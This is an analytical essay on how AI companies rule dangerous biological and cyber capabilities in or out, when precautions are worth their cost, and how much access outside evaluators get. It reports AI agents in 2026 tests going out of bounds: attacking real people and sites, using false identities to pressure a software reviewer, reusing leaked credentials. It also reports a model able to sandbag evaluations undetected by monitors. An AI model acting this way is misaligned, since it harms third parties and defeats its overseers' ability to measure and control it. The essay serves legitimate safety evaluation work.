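The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4.

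| Evaluation | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, gain over internet only | 2.8× or less acceptable; 5× or more a significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

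Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4, and neither decision follows from these figures alone. The gain with Opus 4 was below the limit Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out line on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle zone where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation, yet Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3.

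The caution about Opus 4 was justified because the groups were small. Anthropic gives the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. Even if the ± figures are standard deviations, which would make the result most precise, nine people per group would give a 95% interval for the gain of roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times, much of it above the limit of 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.2 to 2.5, all below the limit, but the Sonnet 4 group had used an earlier checkpoint that Anthropic thought was probably weaker than the released model.

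This trial could not have ruled the capability in, however dangerous the model was, because no score could have reached the upper threshold. The internet-only group averaged 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required an average score of 125%. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required 105% if it means 80 percentage points.

Anthropic also relied on people's impressions. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the models over three days and reported substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of the process, but not from Sonnet 4. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested.

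On the other side, all nine participants in the planning trial made critical mistakes, but so small a trial gives limited reassurance. By the formula used earlier for failed hacking attempts, zero successes among nine people is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%.

The protections included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers. Anthropic kept the option of removing them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It had started preparing them after its previous release, before it knew whether the next model would need them, which made it much easier to apply them while it was unsure about Opus 4.

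### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but the company applied the High safeguards anyway.

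On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the agent scored above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts (63%) but below the experts' consensus score (80%). It scored below the median expert when correcting laboratory procedures in its own words. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models, although even GPT-4o had beaten the average human score.

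SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 had averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get at least four right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually missed, which favors any other model in the comparison.

Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They expected it to substantially help people with laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. There was no comparison group, so this was not an uplift trial. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, listed such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

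OpenAI's main argument was that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, so several gains that each look minor could together move a model past that threshold. A developer that compares each model only with the last one can miss this. If it treats anything up to 10% better as "about the same", five releases can add up to a 61% improvement without prompting a closer look.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said he could not be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as the kind of precaution other developers should copy. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

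### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

A model's hacking ability is easier to confirm than its ability to help with biological weapons, because testers can attack a copy of real software and see whether the attack works. OpenAI went from doubt to a definite finding about GPT-6 Astra in 25 days.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability in cyber. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

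OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI still called its evidence preliminary on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

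OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, presents the evidence that changed the judgement. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark of Chrome flaws that had separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of a well-protected operating system.

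This evidence is much stronger than anything OpenAI had on ChatGPT agent. Weak prompts or too few attempts cannot explain a working attack, and the software's maintainers can check the flaws for themselves. OpenAI describes a browser and an operating system, though, while its definition refers to "many" systems. OpenAI used its judgement and chose the more cautious interpretation.

The evaluations were only one reason for the delay. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it held back a large training run until 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, initially limiting the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The Critical rating contributed to a delay of weeks and led to restricted access. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI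 to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Dangerous capabilities may be harder to rule out in later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI found this by pushing the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. But a low score is less reassuring if the developer can't tell inability from deliberate failure. A high score doesn't have this problem, which is another reason the finding on Astra is more reliable than a finding that a future model is harmless.

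### Anthropic's trials with biologists and its judgement on Mythos 5

Anthropic has also tested how much its models help people who already have biological training. In 2025, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virus-reconstruction task as biologists with only the internet. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists. The score was 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

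Experts scored 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, a 1.73-fold gain. This smaller ratio doesn't show that Mythos Preview helped experts less than the older model had, because the tasks may not have been equally hard and ratios are misleading when the comparison group does well. Even perfect plans would have scored only 2.7 times as high as the internet-only group's, which is less than the 2.8-fold gain that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its 2025 planning trial. For experts, a better measure is how much of the gap between the internet-only score and a perfect score the AI closed, which was about 43% here. The number of plans that would actually work matters even more, but it can't be worked out from an average score.

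*RSP Evaluations*, an outside reader's notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still judged catastrophic risk to be low. The company had to rely heavily on judgement because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests. Its revised policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments.

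In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgments can be true, because a model could save an expert team months of work on known methods without helping the team invent anything.

However, the conclusion depends heavily on how Anthropic words the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic described the next level up, ASL-4, as substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and gave novel weapons design and "substantially accelerating existing processes" as examples. Significant help to well-resourced attackers sounds close to that older description. Someone who thinks trained people are the main danger has good reason to prefer the older description to a threshold about novelty.

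The claim that a model "has not crossed the threshold" is also weaker than the claim that it "is sufficiently far below it", which was the standard in Anthropic's 2025 policy. A model just under the threshold would meet only the weaker one.

### What company reports leave unexplained

In 2025 critics complained that developers published strong scores and declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of its published biology tests, and OpenAI placed it just below High without stating what result would have led to a High rating. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Critics also suspected weak elicitation. One score on AI research tasks rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google DeepMind recalculated it to allow for several attempts.

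Ho and Berg of Epoch AI asked how Anthropic had reached its decision on Opus 4, and whether tests of this kind are good evidence about amateurs making biological weapons. That is a fair question, but the criticism is more serious for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic decided against adding protections for that model. A developer that makes that decision has to show that its tests would have caught a dangerous model, while one that adds protections because of doubt only has to show that the doubt is reasonable. Anthropic wrote that it believed Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in threshold on virology, but to rule the capability out it needed scores below a second, lower threshold.

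Some readers defended the high thresholds, arguing that tests are much easier than real work, so a model could score very well and still be of little use to an attacker. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of danger, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring model is safe.

Anthropic says some of the gaps exist because certain thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, though it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. It makes sense to keep the content of a weapons test secret, but a company could still publish its estimate of how often a dangerous model would fail that test. Without such an estimate, outsiders can't judge how reassuring a model's failure is.

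Later reports improved in some respects. OpenAI gave expert scores for several of ChatGPT agent's tests and explained its rating at some length. The blog post *ChatGPT Agent*, by one of the 2025 critics, still objected that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had the security controls that a High rating requires, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR enough detail about its staff survey on Opus 4.6 for METR to find a miscounted answer. For Astra, OpenAI published the definition of Critical alongside the evidence that the model met it.

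Most of this progress is in explaining why a company did take precautions. Anthropic's move away from yes-or-no thresholds may lead to more sensible decisions, since the old thresholds were sometimes impossible to cross. But it leaves outsiders with fewer fixed commitments to check a reassuring conclusion against.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

People who can't agree on whether a model is dangerous may still agree on what to do. A simple rule is to take a precaution when

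p × a × H > C,

where p is the probability that the model has the capability, a is the share of the harm that the precaution would avert, H is the harm to expect if the model has the capability and nobody takes the precaution, and C is the cost of the precaution. H already allows for the chance that nobody misuses the model. Dividing both sides by a × H gives the cut-off: act if p is above C / (a × H).

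Consider two people who put the probability at 0.5% and 5%. The precaution costs 1 unit and averts half of the harm.

| Size of harm | Cut-off | Expected benefit at 0.5% | Expected benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 2.5, so act | 25, so act |
| 50 | 4% | 0.125, so don't act | 1.25, so act |

Their estimates differ tenfold in both rows, but they reach different decisions only in the second. They would disagree about taking this precaution only if the harm were between 40 and 400 times the cost. Barak's defence of the ChatGPT agent decision follows the same logic. He was unsure about p but thought the possible harm was large enough to justify the safeguards.

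The rule also makes "ruled out" more precise, because it gives the probability below which the precaution stops being worthwhile. When the harm is 1,000, the person who starts at 5% needs a test result that brings their estimate below 0.2%. Even if harmless models always fail the test, a failure lowers the estimate that far only if fewer than 4% of dangerous models would fail too. When the harm is 50, a failure would be enough even if three-quarters of dangerous models would also fail. A developer that says it couldn't rule out a capability should therefore state what probability it would have accepted.

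Splitting a precaution into steps can produce partial agreement. Suppose the harm is 1,000, filters impose a burden of 1 and avert half the harm, and a delay adds a burden of 20 and averts a further 45%. The cut-off probability for adding the delay is 20 / (0.45 × 1,000), or about 4.4%. Both people would install the filters, but only the one at 5% would also delay the release. Anthropic chose the less burdensome kind of precaution for Opus 4, releasing the model and blocking a narrow range of answers.

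### When the harm and the cost are themselves in dispute

The main objection to this rule is that people often disagree about the harm and the cost as much as about the probability. Two people may both put the probability at 1%, but one thinks the harm would be 50 times the cost of a half-effective precaution and the other thinks it would be 5,000 times. Under the rule, the first would take the precaution only if the probability were above 4%, and the second if it were above 0.04%. At 1%, only the second would take it, and a better test of the model is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

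The share of harm that safeguards would prevent is also uncertain. When OpenAI tested ways to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer from Astra about 83% of the time. The real figure should be lower because OpenAI has further layers of filters and monitoring. Even a perfect safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help from another model.

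The downsides of restricting a model are especially hard to agree on in cybersecurity, because restrictions also inconvenience people who repair software. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. If defenders find fewer flaws as a result, the precaution does some harm. Someone who thinks the model would help defenders more than attackers might therefore oppose the restriction even if they were certain that Astra was Critical.

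A developer loses sales when it delays a model, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. If the developer counts only its own losses, it will set its cut-off for delaying a release too high, even when its estimate of the probability is right.

The rule makes evaluations irrelevant to anyone who thinks the harm would be large enough. Someone who thinks it would be a million times the cost of the precaution has a cut-off of 0.0002%, and no practical test could bring their estimate below that. They would want the safeguards on every capable model, whatever its scores. They could discuss with a sceptic how well the safeguards work and who should pay for them without waiting for another evaluation.

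## Outside testers: what they are given and how companies answer them

Most of the evidence about Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra came from the companies that built them. An outsider who doubts it can repeat a company's test or run a new one on the same model, but the company decides what they get to work with.

Outside testers had much better access in December 2026 than a year earlier, but most of the new access is for studying whether models misbehave. Little of it lets anyone check a disputed result about a dangerous capability.

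### What it takes to repeat an evaluation

To repeat an evaluation, a tester needs the original testers' checkpoint, prompts, tools, computing budget, scoring rules and transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did). If any of these is missing, a different result proves little. The first result may have been wrong, or the second tester may have had a weaker version of the model, as happened in some early comparisons of Mythos Preview. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4, so these testers' results may not hold for the version it releases.

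Transcripts let a reader rescore old attempts without running the model again. METR applied three scoring rules to one set of attempts to get its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with those transcripts could check which attempts involved cheating, or try a fourth rule.

An exact repeat of an evaluation also copies its mistakes. If a company gave its model poor tools, an outsider who uses the same tools will get the same low score. A tester who suspects weak elicitation therefore needs permission to change the set-up and enough detail about the original to know what they changed.

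### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before. The paper doesn't match the levels to particular disputes, so the last column below is an inference from what each level contains.

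| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an outsider could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions before release, see written reasoning, try other checkpoints and a version without refusal training, turn filters off | Standing instructions, available tools, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards | Whether a result was noise, came from the wrong version, or reflected a refusal |
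| 2 | Train the model further, change how it picks words, see the probability of each word | Settings used, detailed description of the company's test methods | Whether more effort would have brought out more ability |
| 3 | See and change the model's internal calculations | Full internal reports and transcripts, design of the agent software | Whether the company ran and scored its tests properly, and perhaps whether the model was hiding an ability |

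Testers who can see a model's probabilities can avoid many repeated runs. Suppose a model puts a 30% probability on the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A tester who sees only its answers might ask ten times and get an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Access to the probabilities would show the 30% directly. This doesn't help much with long tasks, where success depends on hundreds of steps, and it can't make up for having too few questions.

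For most disputes over company results, better information would help more than access to the model's internal calculations. To repeat a company's test of an agent, an outsider needs the design of the agent software and ideally the transcripts, which come only at level 3, but not the internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, so a company could offer level 1 access to the model with level 3 information. The main exception is a model that may be underperforming on purpose, as OpenAI found Astra could do without its monitors noticing. Access to internal calculations has helped researchers uncover hidden behaviour in models that anyone can download, but Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model by January 2026.

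How much time testers get also matters. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat a test that went wrong.

Even level 3 access wouldn't settle whether a written test predicts laboratory work, or what level of ability should trigger stronger protections.

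### The UK institute's tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets access that other outsiders don't, including permission to turn off a developer's filters. In late July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It turned off the filters that block hacking requests and left the agents connected to the open internet so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

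In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, which formed a few connected sequences. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent broke out of the test environment, which was deliberately connected to the internet.

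Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between these rates, but it assumes that the runs were independent. They weren't, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online. Sol's actions included reusing a credential that another company's agent had left public, according to OpenAI (2026). The runs therefore show that both models can behave this way, but they are weak evidence about how much more often Mythos 5 does so.

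AISI's own set-up was partly responsible. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but gave no rules for using the internet. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could measure how much each mistake mattered by correcting one at a time and repeating the runs on a simulated internet.

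The tests also exposed weak monitoring. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the alert came from general security software instead of monitoring of the test itself. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding monitors that can block actions as they happen.

### How the companies replied

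Anthropic replied that the normal layers of protection were off, so the test conditions didn't reflect its standard models. OpenAI replied that the conditions didn't represent everyday use. According to TRT Haber, the Turkish broadcaster that reported both statements, AISI answered that it routinely tests models with safeguards off and internet access on. AISI said the incident happened under very specific conditions, but that it hadn't expected deception on this level.

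The companies agree with AISI that the test conditions were unlike those in which the public uses the models, but the two sides disagree about what follows from that. The companies' reply is a good answer to the fear that an ordinary customer's chatbot will soon do the same, but it does little to show what the model might do if an attacker got past its filters or a company's own staff ran it with fewer of them. AISI specifically warned about agents with privileged access inside companies.

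Turning off the filters also doesn't explain why the models attempted these actions, since a filter can only block what a model attempts. The companies' reply would be more persuasive if they published results for the same challenge with the filters on. OpenAI's post on the incident didn't include those results.

OpenAI disclosed another case the same day. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for hacking ability, had told the models they had no internet access when they did. One of them broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI blamed a configuration error. But in Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a source said the connection was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures. A written test plan signed by both sides beforehand would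 show which account is right. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and conditions for stopping a test.

### Why results with and without safeguards belong together

A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, while a test of the released product measures how much of that ability a user can access. Two hypothetical models could each give useful help with 4% of dangerous requests as released, yet differ in what they can do with safeguards off.

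| | Helps with safeguards off | Share of that help that gets past the safeguards | Helps as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 4% |

A tester with access only to the products would rate models A and B as equally safe. If someone then found a reliable way round the safeguards, model A would help with 80% of the requests and model B with 10%. A tester with access only to the versions without safeguards would rate model A as dangerous, however well its safeguards worked.

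Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o and o1, which are now old models. Both scored between 70% and 75% on a chemistry test. When the researchers reworded the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters. They recommend that companies report both kinds of test and give government institutes the versions without safeguards.

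### Conflicting results on GPT-6 Astra

AISI's September result shows how hard it can be to compare a company's figures with an outsider's. This time the whole test was a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra with its hacking filters off completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the agreed limits in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If those are the counts, two models equally inclined and able to attack would differ this much less than 1% of the time.

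OpenAI had reported nearly the reverse. In its tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket objected that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the outside testers' findings, although the accompanying system card described them.

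Part of the explanation may be that AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which depend on a model's ability as well as its inclination to attack. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 50% of runs and completed one in eight of those attempts, while Astra attempted one in 35% of runs and completed five in six. Sol would complete attacks in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, even though Astra tried less often.

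That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that never exceeds its limits would never complete such an attack. The tasks, the filters or the version of Astra must also have differed in some way that mattered. OpenAI and AISI could find out which by publishing attempts separately from completions and then running each other's tasks on the same checkpoint.

### Reporting standards and shared testing

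So far, standards have done more to give testers and companies a shared vocabulary than to change what companies provide. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to test the claim. Researchers have also published templates that let companies describe a test without revealing hazardous details. But Charnock and colleagues found that access varied between evaluations and that companies often gave evaluators information they couldn't verify. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, which is much less useful than seeing those results.

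In November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for testing AI systems. Business Standard reports that they include stating exactly what a test is meant to measure, judging whole conversations instead of single answers, and counting needless refusals as well as harmful help. These are sensible, but they mostly concern how a company designs its tests, and most testing still happens inside the companies.

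In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally resisted attempts to get round their safeguards, and that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude. A company that publishes a comparison in which its rival does better gives readers less reason to suspect bias. Anthropic also argued that no single team can think of every useful test. But much of the exchange tested how models behave in difficult simulated situations, so it did little to settle how much the models could help an attacker.

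The American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave both institutes several versions of their own filters, with design details and known weaknesses, so that the institutes could look for ways around them. This information makes a test better because a tester who knows where a filter is weak doesn't have to spend days guessing.

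Testers can lose this access quickly. Anthropic didn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, although it gave the model to American testers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House then asked both companies to keep their next models from foreign institutes until American agencies had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this to ITPro. AISI did get to test OpenAI's Astra before its release, so that month it could check only one of the two companies' flagship models.

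### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. One argument for embedding them is that waiting to test the final checkpoint is too late. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from such work, but the point is correct.

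For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they used them. METR could publish only the private information that the companies approved.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The six-person team has company computers and office space. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

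OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with approved staff only |
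| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and later the monitoring | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal calculations during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Only SecureBio's review directly concerns a dangerous capability of the kind that caused the disputes over biology, and its publication rights are among the weakest. Goodfire's work does give outsiders access to the internals of a closed model. Charnock and colleagues had found no example of such access in January.

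Critics said that OpenAI's programme fell short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but also concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept the pledge.

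The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo can speak to, while an employee can usually speak to colleagues without the company choosing them first. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from those staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Still, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

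Neither programme seems to have published a full assessment by early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November, so its six weeks would end just before Christmas at the earliest. Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March 2027.

### Secrecy, hazardous information, cost and dependence

Some of the information that companies have good reason to keep secret is also evidence about risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a rival copy it, but they could also help an evaluator judge what the model learned. CNA reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

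A company's control over which reviews are published can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose three in ten reviews would be worrying, and a company approves all the reassuring ones but only one in three of the worrying ones. Only one in eight published reviews would then be worrying. If evaluators may announce that a company blocked a review, readers can at least count the missing ones, so the right to explain such limits is almost as valuable as access.

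Hazardous information needs stricter limits, because transcripts of a biology test may name pathogens or show how to get past a filter, and a leak could do lasting harm. Charnock and colleagues suggest redaction, reading rooms on company premises, and software that lets outsiders study a model without taking a copy. These precautions would protect most of the material while still letting evaluators work with it. The July tests raise a different danger, which is that an evaluation can reach real people. But OpenAI's own tests had also reached real people, at Hugging Face, so this is a reason to contain tests better whoever runs them.

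Outside testing takes time from company staff, can delay a release, and needs evaluators, who are scarce. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier AI laboratory. He is right about a full audit, but six people can check a few specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

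Evaluators' dependence on the companies is harder to fix. The companies choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back, so an evaluator has a reason to avoid being too troublesome even if nobody applies pressure. Anthropic directly pays its other evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets those criteria depends partly on how much the joint business matters to it.

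Non-profits that bring their own funding avoid the commercial tie but still need the company's permission to test. There are also few of them, and one, METR, works inside both companies, has investigated incidents at both, and is due to review AISI's July tests. If METR consistently missed a kind of problem, the same mistake could appear in several reports that readers take to be independent. A shared fund, with someone other than the companies assigning the evaluators, would reduce the pressure on evaluators to please the company they are testing. It would also make it easier to send a second team to check the first one's work.
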